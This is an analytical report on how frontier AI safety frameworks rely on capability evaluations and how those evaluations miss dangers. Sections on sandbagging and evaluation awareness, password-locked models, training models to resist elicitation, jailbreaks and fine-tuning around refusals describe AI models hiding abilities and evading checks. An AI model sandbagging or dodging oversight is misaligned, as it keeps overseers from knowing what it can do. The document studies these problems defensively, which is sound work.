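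The gap between the alert and the critical level is sensible. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test and the alert to 60. A model whose true ability is 85 would still set off the alert if poor elicitation lowered its score by 20 points. But if the model scored 30 because the testers lacked a tool it needed, the alert would not go off despite the gap.

Safety cases can also depend on evaluations. DeepMind's safety case on scheming, which outside reviewers criticized, took its main evidence from them. A company that does this uses evaluations both to decide whether it needs a safety case and to supply much of the evidence in it.

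METR compared the companies' policies and found that they share an intention to run evaluations in a way that doesn't underestimate a model's full capabilities. It also found that they commit to halting development if worrying capabilities emerge before suitable protections are in place. Halting development is the strongest measure a framework contains, and it too depends on someone noticing the capability. In an earlier version of the comparison, which covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, METR wrote that all three intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is a fairly weak promise.

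### Gated and baseline protection compared

The main differences are easier to see side by side:

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3 | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place whatever the tests show | Ordinary refusal training and usage policies | ASL-2 standard | Ordinary safeguards, and coverage in Risk Reports | Ordinary safety training and policies |
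| Waits for a finding | High-standard security and safeguards against misuse | ASL-3 security and deployment safeguards | Measures tied to the remaining thresholds | Response plan, safety case, higher security |
| Uncertain result | Advisory group can order deeper tests | Anthropic acts as though the model had crossed | Feeds into the overall estimate of risk | Alert threshold leaves a margin |
| Clear result below the threshold | No further action | Model keeps ASL-2 | Model still counts in the overall estimate | No response plan |

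Most of the expensive safeguards are in the second row of the table. The frameworks differ more in how they treat uncertainty, and version 2 of Anthropic's framework was the strictest about this as written. None of them handles a clear, reassuring but wrong evaluation result well, although version 3 of Anthropic's framework at least keeps a model with such a result under review.

OpenAI now does more than its written framework requires. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Because this cutoff is based on general ability, the monitoring would probably continue even if a test missed a particular hacking skill. Other measures still depended on evaluation results. For example,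 OpenAI extended monitoring to everything its model Astra did with tools only after concluding that Astra might be Critical.

Later announcements are consistent with this. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged protections by a model's stage, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse on release. If the rewritten framework adopts this arrangement, some protections could apply to a model because of its stage, whatever its evaluation scores. Until then, these announcements describe current practice, which OpenAI can change more easily than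 a framework.

### Where one mistake is enough

A single point of failure is a component whose failure makes the whole system fail. The evaluation is not quite a single point of failure in any of these frameworks, because people look at the results before the company acts on them. But those people are a real second check only if they know something they did not learn from the tests.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works mainly from a report on the evaluation results. The group has an advantage over a rule based only on scores because its members might notice that a test was badly designed, or might have seen colleagues do things with the model that its scores would not predict. But they cannot consider an ability that nobody has seen, and in that case their agreement adds little evidence beyond the test results.

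A deep dive is a better second check, because human experts will try things that an automated test does not. But the framework presents it as something the group requests when it needs more evidence, and low scores give the group less reason to request one. Low scores also give OpenAI less reason to seek outside testing. It brings in third-party evaluators when it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, for example because of the Capabilities Report, and may seek outside testing of safeguards, particularly for models above the High capability threshold.

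The timing of the deep dive matters a good deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the automated tests miss 10 percent of dangerous models and a deep dive independently misses 20 percent. If OpenAI ran both on every model and treated either alarm as enough, only 2 percent of dangerous models would go undetected. If it ordered a deep dive only after an automated alarm, at least 10 percent would, because the models that the automated tests missed would never get a deep dive.

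The miss rate would be higher still if a reassuring deep dive could cancel an automated alarm. A fifth of the 90 percent that the automated tests caught would then slip through as well, for a total of 28 percent. In the earlier worked example, where a misuse attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 against the strong stack and 0.125 against the baseline, the chance of harm would be about 0.003 with both tests on every model, 0.013 with deep dives only after an alarm, and 0.036 if deep dives could cancel alarms. A second check run only after a positive result helps avoid false alarms but cannot find anything the first test missed.

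OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests. These could expose a bad test even when nothing looks wrong. How much they help will depend on how often they happen and whether they happen before OpenAI releases a model that the bad test cleared.

In one part of OpenAI's framework, an evaluation substitutes for a safeguard altogether. To show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims for each route to harm. One is that the model can't carry out the tasks involved by itself. The column for possible safeguards lists "Not applicable" for this claim, because the evidence for it is a capability evaluation. If OpenAI relied on this claim alone for some route and the evaluation was wrong, that route would have no other protection that the company had checked. It would be safer to require a second claim, such as effective oversight,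 whenever the first is a lack of ability.

Since its rewrite, Anthropic has strengthened outside review by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors to the company's board, the authority to request external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. This is better than letting managers choose the reviewers. The August report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude's review may well catch errors in the reasoning, but it is hard to count it as an independent check because part of the question is whether Claude models might be misaligned in ways that people have not detected.

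Internal checks also need people to carry them out. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounted a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The advisory group can judge only what staff give it, so a loss of specialist staff would weaken both the tests and the review of them.

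OpenAI has since given more outsiders access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes a pilot in which four organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Based on that description, they are better placed to find a weak monitor than a model that has been put on the wrong side of a capability threshold, though people who spend weeks with a model may notice both.

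### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

The researchers Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that the companies' safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. The companies admit plenty of uncertainty in these frameworks, so the criticism must be about what a developer has to believe to act on them. A promise to add safeguards if a model reaches some capability level protects people only if the developer has thought of the right dangers, has set the level low enough, will notice when a model reaches it, and can have working safeguards ready in time.

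A developer could be fairly confident in each of these five conditions and still have little reason to be confident that all of them hold. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold about 59 percent of the time. The conditions are surely not independent, so this figure is only a rough illustration, but it shows how several reasonable-sounding judgments can combine into a weak assurance about something as serious as thousands of deaths.

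OpenAI accepts that an evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, yet a score below the threshold may still be enough for "no further action". That makes sense only if the model's true ability is unlikely to be much higher than its score.

The developers' best reply is that they have allowed for uncertainty. In 2025 all three companies added safeguards because they could not rule out a danger, and OpenAI did so again with Astra. The companies also revise their frameworks and learn from use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, during limited internal use, failed in ways its evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring access. On this view, a framework doesn't need to be right the first time, as long as the company limits use at first and corrects its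 mistakes.

Protecting every model as though it were dangerous would also be expensive and frustrate users. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that the model's extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Applying all these safeguards to every small model would improve safety too little to justify the expense and disruption.

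This reply is persuasive about mistakes that are noticed early and do limited damage, but much less so about the harms these frameworks exist to prevent. OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if, among other things, the severe harm from it would be felt immediately or could not feasibly be remedied. A company has the least chance to learn from its first mistake in those cases. Collman, Rogero and Brewer therefore seem right about a reassuring result in the most dangerous areas, but less so about the frameworks as a whole. Anthropic conceded part of their point when it expressed doubts about ruling out a threshold and rewrote its policy two weeks later.

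### Legal force

These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but lawmakers have since given them legal force, mostly by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow one. Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (TensorFeed). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to writing and following a safety and security framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's framework under the California law and as the public summary of its European one. OpenAI (2026) explains that its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond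 what the law requires. The laws make it harder for a company to skip a promised test or quietly drop a safeguard. But they largely let developers set the capability thresholds, so a company that tests as promised, misses a capability and releases the model with baseline safeguards may well have met all its legal requirements.

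## How an evaluation misses a dangerous capability

A frontier safety framework responds only to abilities that somebody has noticed. Testers can miss one because they used the model badly, tested for something else, chose a test that couldn't detect it, or misread the results. A model can also gain an ability after testing ends or hide it during testing. More testing fixes some of these problems but not others.

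### Weak elicitation

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With better scaffolding (the software around the model) from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent of the flaws on its first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. The first score therefore reflected the testers' scaffolding at least as much as the model's ability.

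Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. There is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a model can do. A model that fails at every component of a dangerous task might still pick up the missing skills from material a user gives it.

A reassuring test result is still evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the tests miss capable models. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the tests missed one in ten capable models, and a model that passed had about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If the tests had missed half of the capable models, the chance would have been 11 percent. Developers rarely know the miss rate, and measuring it would take a set of models known to have the ability.

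Better elicitation goes a long way toward answering the argument when the danger is human misuse, especially by amateurs. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators need only be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators can test versions of the model that have no refusal training, and they can fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights, and they may be too small against a hostile state with its own specialists. Elicitation is a weak answer when the danger is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no person has discovered.

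Safety training can make even routine elicitation harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals tended to lower the model's scores in expert red teaming and in tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. That version also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

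Outside testers have less control. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes their attempts to measure Claude Fable 5, whose extra safeguards kept flagged prompts from reaching the model. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal, which they could score as a failure. Either way, a careless tester could publish a score well below what Fable 5 can do.

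### Threats without a test

Developers can't test for everything, so they choose the threats that worry them most. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic narrowed its analysis of weapons to chemical and biological ones, reasoning that radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on scarce materials than on knowledge. It kept working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. This priority seems sensible, but if the reasoning is wrong for some future model, Anthropic will have fewer test results that could reveal the mistake.

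A company can also test an ability without treating it as a major threat. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skill extensively, but its August risk report leaves cyberattacks out of the core threat models. Zvi Mowshowitz calls this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks that in practice Anthropic's report has to deal with them.

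Defining a dangerous capability too narrowly can have the same effect as not testing for it. In its February report, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate research and development in key fields. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that AI progress could speed up dramatically well before full automation. A model might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic could correctly find that such a model was below the threshold of full automation and still face much of the danger that the threshold was meant to identify.

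Anthropic also used a model's skill at AI research as an early proxy for its skill at dangerous research in other fields. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of models with human experts in several fields. If a model became able to automate some kind of weapons research before AI research, tests of its skill at AI research would give no warning.

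Some threats have no test because nobody has thought of them. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genomic data as well as text might identify biological dangers that people overlook. Open-ended red teaming can help because participants don't have to follow a fixed list of questions, but they still bring their own ideas of what an attack looks like.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

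A test can address the right threat and still say almost nothing about a particular model. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, explain why with a formula from educational testing. It gives the chance that a test-taker passes one question:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into P, the probability of passing. The information the question provides about ability is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when the test-taker has an even chance of passing. A question that a model passes 99 percent of the time provides about a twenty-fifth of that maximum.

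A test is saturated when a model passes nearly everything, and its score then can't show whether the model is competent or exceptional. A model that fails nearly everything can also improve a good deal before its score moves.

Anthropic's tests of automated AI research reached the first of these limits in early 2026. On one internal suite, which asks a model to improve machine-learning code and train small models, Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. On a second suite, based on research by Anthropic staff, it scored 0.613. Anthropic would have counted a score below 0.6 as evidence that the model wasn't equivalent to an entry-level researcher. This rule-out threshold came from the suite designer's judgment, and Opus 4.6 barely exceeded it, but the suite could no longer rule out entry-level research ability.

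Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating the company's research. METR found that, because most of the tests were saturated, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff.

Anthropic surveyed 16 staff members on whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at the company. It reported that none of them put the probability above 50 percent. Staff said that the model couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. These observations from people who worked with the model are useful because a benchmark could easily have missed them.

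The headline result was much weaker evidence because the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic would have obtained the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 percent", or letting people write in any number.

Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them strongly, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, it could correct errors in only one direction and would have missed anyone who misread the question and answered "unlikely".

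METR (2026) noted in the summary of its original review that one of the five never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50 percent and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report.

METR also criticized the survey's wording. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and its key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor. It was more concerned about whether people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, which its own earlier experiments with software developers had led it to doubt.

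METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied heavily on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use in which no one had credibly reported such automation. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. But a developer most needs to know what a model can do when deciding whether to release it, and evidence from months of public use isn't available then. Anthropic deserves credit for sharing the survey questions and for allowing a critical review to be published when it could have vetoed it.

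The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, beat top human performance on every task in the automated research suite, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. Anthropic judged that the model still couldn't replace the company's researchers, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

Anthropic has since built a harder test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic has already solved internally. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85 percent could fully replace its research staff. CoBench is better than the survey because it can still register improvement. However, Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so the score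 doesn't measure the share of everyday research problems that a model can handle.

A low score from an unreliable grader could also easily conceal a capable model. One of Anthropic's biology evaluations tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus while evading DNA suppliers' checks. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one of ten viruses, but Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that wouldn't, and it plans to retire the test.

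### Ability gained after testing

An evaluation measures a model with the tools available at the time. Afterwards, users write better scaffolding, developers connect the model to new software, and some customers train it further. Barnett and Thiergart note that such improvements have let models perform as well as much larger ones.

Developers try to allow for this. Anthropic's survey question covered the next three months and assumed modest improvements in tools, although people may use a model for much longer than that. Under their frameworks, developers also look for precursor abilities, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one and give them time to prepare. This works if the gap between the two is wide enough. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no guarantee of such a gap, or even that the easier skill will appear first. A single improvement in scaffolding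 could raise a model's scores on both tasks on the same day, with no round of tests in between.

The tested model may also differ from the released one. Most of the human red teamers for Mythos 5.1 used an earlier version, which Anthropic considers representative, and some of the staff in the February survey had used versions that weren't final. Mowshowitz notes a similar problem with Anthropic's reviews before internal use, where most or all of the evidence comes from older versions, though he concedes that avoiding this would be expensive. The obvious way to catch capability gains after release is to test again, especially when better tools appear.

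### Ambiguous results

Sometimes tests produce plenty of evidence, but people still have to guess what it means. Anthropic's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. For Mythos 5.1, the company asked outside experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the help saves an expert meaningful time.

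In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

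Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap in this exercise, which could suggest that the model already replaces scarce expertise. It still judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and tended to make mistakes that only experts would catch. That judgment was reasonable, but the evidence was mixed and another careful group could have decided differently. Anthropic restricted access to the model's advanced biology abilities anyway, which limited the harm if its judgment was wrong.

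Anthropic had less evidence when it tested whether the model could run covert influence campaigns. The helpful-only version scored within the range for the second of Anthropic's danger tiers. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair reasons to build a better test, but neither is evidence that the model lacks the ability.

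Mowshowitz expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as though it had crossed their written threshold, even if it hasn't. This is a useful safeguard against a badly written threshold. He also thinks that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, developers will change the threshold or find a way around it. This is dangerous when the model seems harmless only because evaluations missed a capability.

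### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

Testers usually assume that a model is trying. A model that sandbags may hold back only when it detects that it is being evaluated. METR (2026) calls this detection evaluation awareness. Anthropic found no instances of sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use, but it did find that the model was unusually good at controlling its visible reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

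Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that clumsy training could cause sandbagging by accident, even if the model isn't scheming. For example, a developer might train a model to stop refusing, and the model might learn to give poor answers instead.

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well people can catch sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

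The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and misclassified all three honest models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Training was much better at recovering hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. After training on a single correct answer from the relevant test, both sandbaggers performed at full strength. Some of the honest models improved too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This ambiguity matters less for a developer deciding how strong its safeguards should be than it did in the game, because the higher score is the better guide to what the model can do, whatever the reason for the lower one.

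The method needs a correct answer to train on. Barnett and Thiergart argue that it therefore breaks down for abilities beyond those of any human, and for new kinds of attack that nobody can demonstrate. The sandbaggers in the game may also have been unusually easy to unlock, because the red team created them with passwords. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) adds that researchers can train models to resist reinforcement learning meant to draw out their abilities, including those in biosecurity and AI research.

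Researchers have tried several less demanding methods, including adding small random changes to a model's weights. This normally makes a model worse, but it can disrupt sandbagging and raise the model's score. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), a single random change produced an improvement that suggested sandbagging in 61 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the model. The method requires access to the weights, and the researchers found no single setting that worked for every model and test.

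Fonseca Rivera and colleagues look for suspicious patterns in the answers. Their formula predicts that a model of a given ability will pass most easy questions and fail most hard ones, so a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones may be holding back on some of them. To test the method, they told models that this was an evaluation and to be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only in certain cases. The investigators weren't told which runs to suspect, and they set the detection threshold so that it would also flag 10 percent of ordinary models.

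The first check caught at least 80 percent of the runs in which models held back selectively. It can miss a model that holds back on everything, because such a model looks like a weaker one answering honestly. A second check, meant for those cases, compares a model's estimated ability with its own past results, but a new model has none. The experiment used a benchmark of harmful requests, where holding back meant refusing more often, so the detection rates may not carry over to tests of dangerous skills.

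If 10 models in 1,000 were sandbagging, a method that caught 8 of them and had a false alarm rate of 10 percent would also flag 99 of the other 990. That would be a nuisance for someone checking every model on the internet, but a developer with a handful of new models a year can investigate each alarm.

Some sandbagging is crude and easy to detect. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that when researchers told the small model Llama-3-8B to underperform on multiple-choice questions, it favored certain answer positions regardless of what the answers were. But a more capable model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector that works well against one fixed sandbagger can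 fail once somebody retrains the model to avoid it.

In these experiments, people had told or trained the models to underperform. The results show that detection is unreliable against a determined opponent, but not how often leading models sandbag on their own. For now, weak elicitation and saturated tests are better-documented causes of missed capabilities.

### Random and systematic misses

Some misses are random, meaning that another test of the same kind could easily come out differently. A model may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, or a red team may happen to include an expert who, unlike most, finds the model useless. Other misses are systematic and recur in every test of the same kind. If the testers lack a necessary tool, the model will score low however many times they run the test.

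Suppose there is a chance s that some shared flaw makes every test of a given kind miss the ability. If there is no such flaw, each test still has an independent chance r of missing it. The chance that all n tests miss is then

P(all miss) = s + (1 − s) × rⁿ

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a shared cause makes every test miss the ability, and that otherwise each test independently misses it 30 percent of the time. One test then misses the ability about 34 percent of the time, three tests all miss it about 8 percent of the time, and ten tests all miss it about 5 percent of the time. Adding more tests of the same kind can't lower the figure below 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but common-cause failures among safeguards follow the same pattern.

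Most of the routes to a miss can involve both kinds:

| Route | Random part | Systematic part |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too few attempts or prompts | A missing tool, or refusals that lower every score |
| No test for the threat | Little | Nobody asks the right question |
| Test too easy or too hard | Noise around the pass mark | Scores stuck near the top or bottom, or a faulty grader |
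| Ability gained later | Little | Every test before release comes too early |
| Ambiguous results | Which experts took part | The same people resolve doubts in the same direction |
| Sandbagging | Clumsy or inconsistent underperformance | The model recognizes every test of that kind |

More attempts, more experts and larger surveys address the problems in the middle column. A survey of 160 staff would have been less noisy than one of 16, but it would have had the same blind spot if the lowest answer was still "less than 50 percent". The problems in the right-hand column require a different kind of evidence. In the auditing game, training on one correct answer did more to reveal the hidden ability than many hours of reading transcripts and trying prompts.

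Systematic misses can also spread from one company to another. In the earlier example, ten developers' evaluations each had an independent 10 percent chance of missing a capability, so the chance that at least one would miss it was 65 percent. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, that chance would fall to 10 percent, but any miss would affect all ten developers at once.

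## What a missed capability does to the other layers

Suppose a developer with safeguards like Anthropic's trains a small, cheap model that could guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. The capability evaluations miss this, so the developer concludes that the model needs only baseline safeguards and releases it to the public. Someone who wants to start an epidemic then opens an account.

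This example uses a small model because Anthropic's largest models would probably keep their protection. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it requires the stronger ASL-3 safeguards for every model whose general abilities match or exceed those of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. A very capable model would therefore get them even if its biology tests missed a dangerous capability. Anthropic examines weaker models more closely, and a mistake about one of them matters more.

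Anthropic's decisions about Claude Opus 4 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 show how it sorts models into safeguard levels. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The two models' margins of error were 11 and 13 points, so their ranges overlap, but expert testers also found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 on the ASL-2 baseline and gave Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them. The decision was reasonable given the testers' findings, but that one decision determined most of each model's other protections.

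### Refusal training and classifiers

The missed capability affects refusal training least. Anthropic trains even its ASL-2 models to refuse harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons, so the small model would refuse a direct question about making such a weapon.

The misuser can probably get around the model's refusals. Anthropic's report describes universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole topic, not just for one question. Many are public, and they work on most current models that lack classifiers. Once the developer learned of the capability, it could train the model to refuse more firmly, but it would have to test and release a new version, and some jailbreaks would probably still work.

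Fine-tuning is another way around refusals. In February, the most capable base for Anthropic's fine-tuned models was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had only ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic filters the training data that customers submit and checks that the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, though it turns these checks off in a few cases it considers especially low-risk. It also gives a fine-tuned model the same safeguard level as the original, so if that level was too low because an evaluation missed a capability, it would be too low for the fine-tuned model as well.

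The biggest loss is the classifiers, which Anthropic runs on its ASL-3 models but doesn't list among its ASL-2 protections. The small model would also benefit little from Anthropic's bug bounty, because participants try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions past classifiers, which this model doesn't have. The bounty pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 a month have taken part on average.

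The developer could close this gap fairly quickly if it already ran suitable classifiers on other models. Some classifiers, called probes, read a model's internal activity. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model, but the Frontier Model Forum says retraining is often quick. Changing an existing classifier's behavior can take only days. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that secretly weakened the model's help with building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!* recounts the angry response from developers and researchers. By June 11, Anthropic (2026) had changed the safeguard to openly pass such requests to another model.

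Building strong classifiers for a new danger takes longer. Anthropic had spent months on Fable's classifiers before that launch. A developer also has to make sure its classifiers cover all of a model's traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic failed to do this for some of its contractors for eleven months.

### Monitoring and access

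Anthropic expects that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. That leaves time for monitoring to catch the project before it succeeds. In September 2026, WDBO carried a report that Anthropic had found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request was for help making a virus more harmful.

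Anthropic enforces its usage policy on ASL-2 models too, so it could still close the misuser's account. But staff who believe a model can't help with weapons have less reason to study its biology conversations. They may also have fewer conversations to study. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced that the company would keep all traffic on those models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The rule also covers future models of similar or greater ability, so it would exclude the small model. Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic stores none of their conversations.

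The developer can start keeping conversations as soon as it discovers the capability, but it can't recover those it has already deleted. If the discovery took four months, a 30-day retention rule would have preserved only about a quarter of the misuser's project. If the developer had kept no conversations, staff might never learn who had asked for what.

A positive evaluation result doesn't always lead to better monitoring. In February, Anthropic said it had given less priority to searching stored ASL-3 conversations for jailbreaks because the results weren't useful enough. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it let eligible customers use the model without data retention until a new system was ready. That system keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure, where software can check it for misuse.

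Access limits would have made the misuser's job harder from the start. Anthropic vets organizations that want to use an ASL-3 model without its biology classifiers. In February, one large life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had one. These figures exclude a separate service for US government users with security clearances. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for life science institutions and reviews their biosafety and security controls before giving them a less restricted service, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The small model has no biology classifiers, so every customer effectively has an exemption without being vetted.

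Access limits can be restored faster than any other layer, as long as the model runs only on computers the developer controls. Anthropic temporarily suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, for example. But a misuser would keep everything the model had already written. Anthropic thinks sustained help matters most, but acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. Mowshowitz is more worried about short exchanges, since a group stuck on only one or two problems might need only one good answer, in which case even a fast suspension could come too late.

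### Stolen weights and incident response

The misuser in this example does not need to steal the weights, because the model is already available. A thief could still want them in order to remove the refusal training or avoid losing access later.

After a positive result, Anthropic would have kept the weights under ASL-3 security, which includes limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so that copying several terabytes would take longer and attract notice. Some of its other controls, such as the hardware keys that staff use to log in, probably protect much of the company whatever a model's tests show. The developer could move the small model's weights behind stronger controls once it learned of the danger, but this would not secure any copy that someone had already made.

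A correct test result would have helped less against a hostile state than against thieves whom ASL-3 security could have stopped. Anthropic designed that security to stop most criminals and other attackers without state backing. Its system card for Mythos 5 acknowledges that a determined and highly sophisticated state might have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

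Staff who respond to incidents would misjudge how serious a report was. For its ASL-3 models, Anthropic hires outside firms to search criminal forums for jailbreaks that apply to chemical and biological weapons, and for login keys stolen from exempt organizations. Its response to a jailbreak depends partly on how well the jailbreak preserves the model's abilities. If someone reported a jailbreak of the small model, staff might give it low priority because they believed the model had no dangerous abilities.

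Users could still report a dangerous answer directly, and a good report might reveal that the evaluation had missed the capability. The developer could then suspend the model quickly, but a proper fix might take much longer. Anthropic found that fixing privately discovered jailbreaks had taken longer than it hoped, even for its protected models.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A single judgment can determine both who gets access and what the classifiers block, as with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Each Fable model has the same weights as the Mythos model with the same number. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra classifiers, and offers Mythos, with some of those classifiers removed, only to organizations it has vetted.

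The arrangement began with hacking in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group that defended important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that less than three months later the company was releasing a model of the same class to everyone. By then it had classifiers it considered strong enough. In over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity classifiers, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one.

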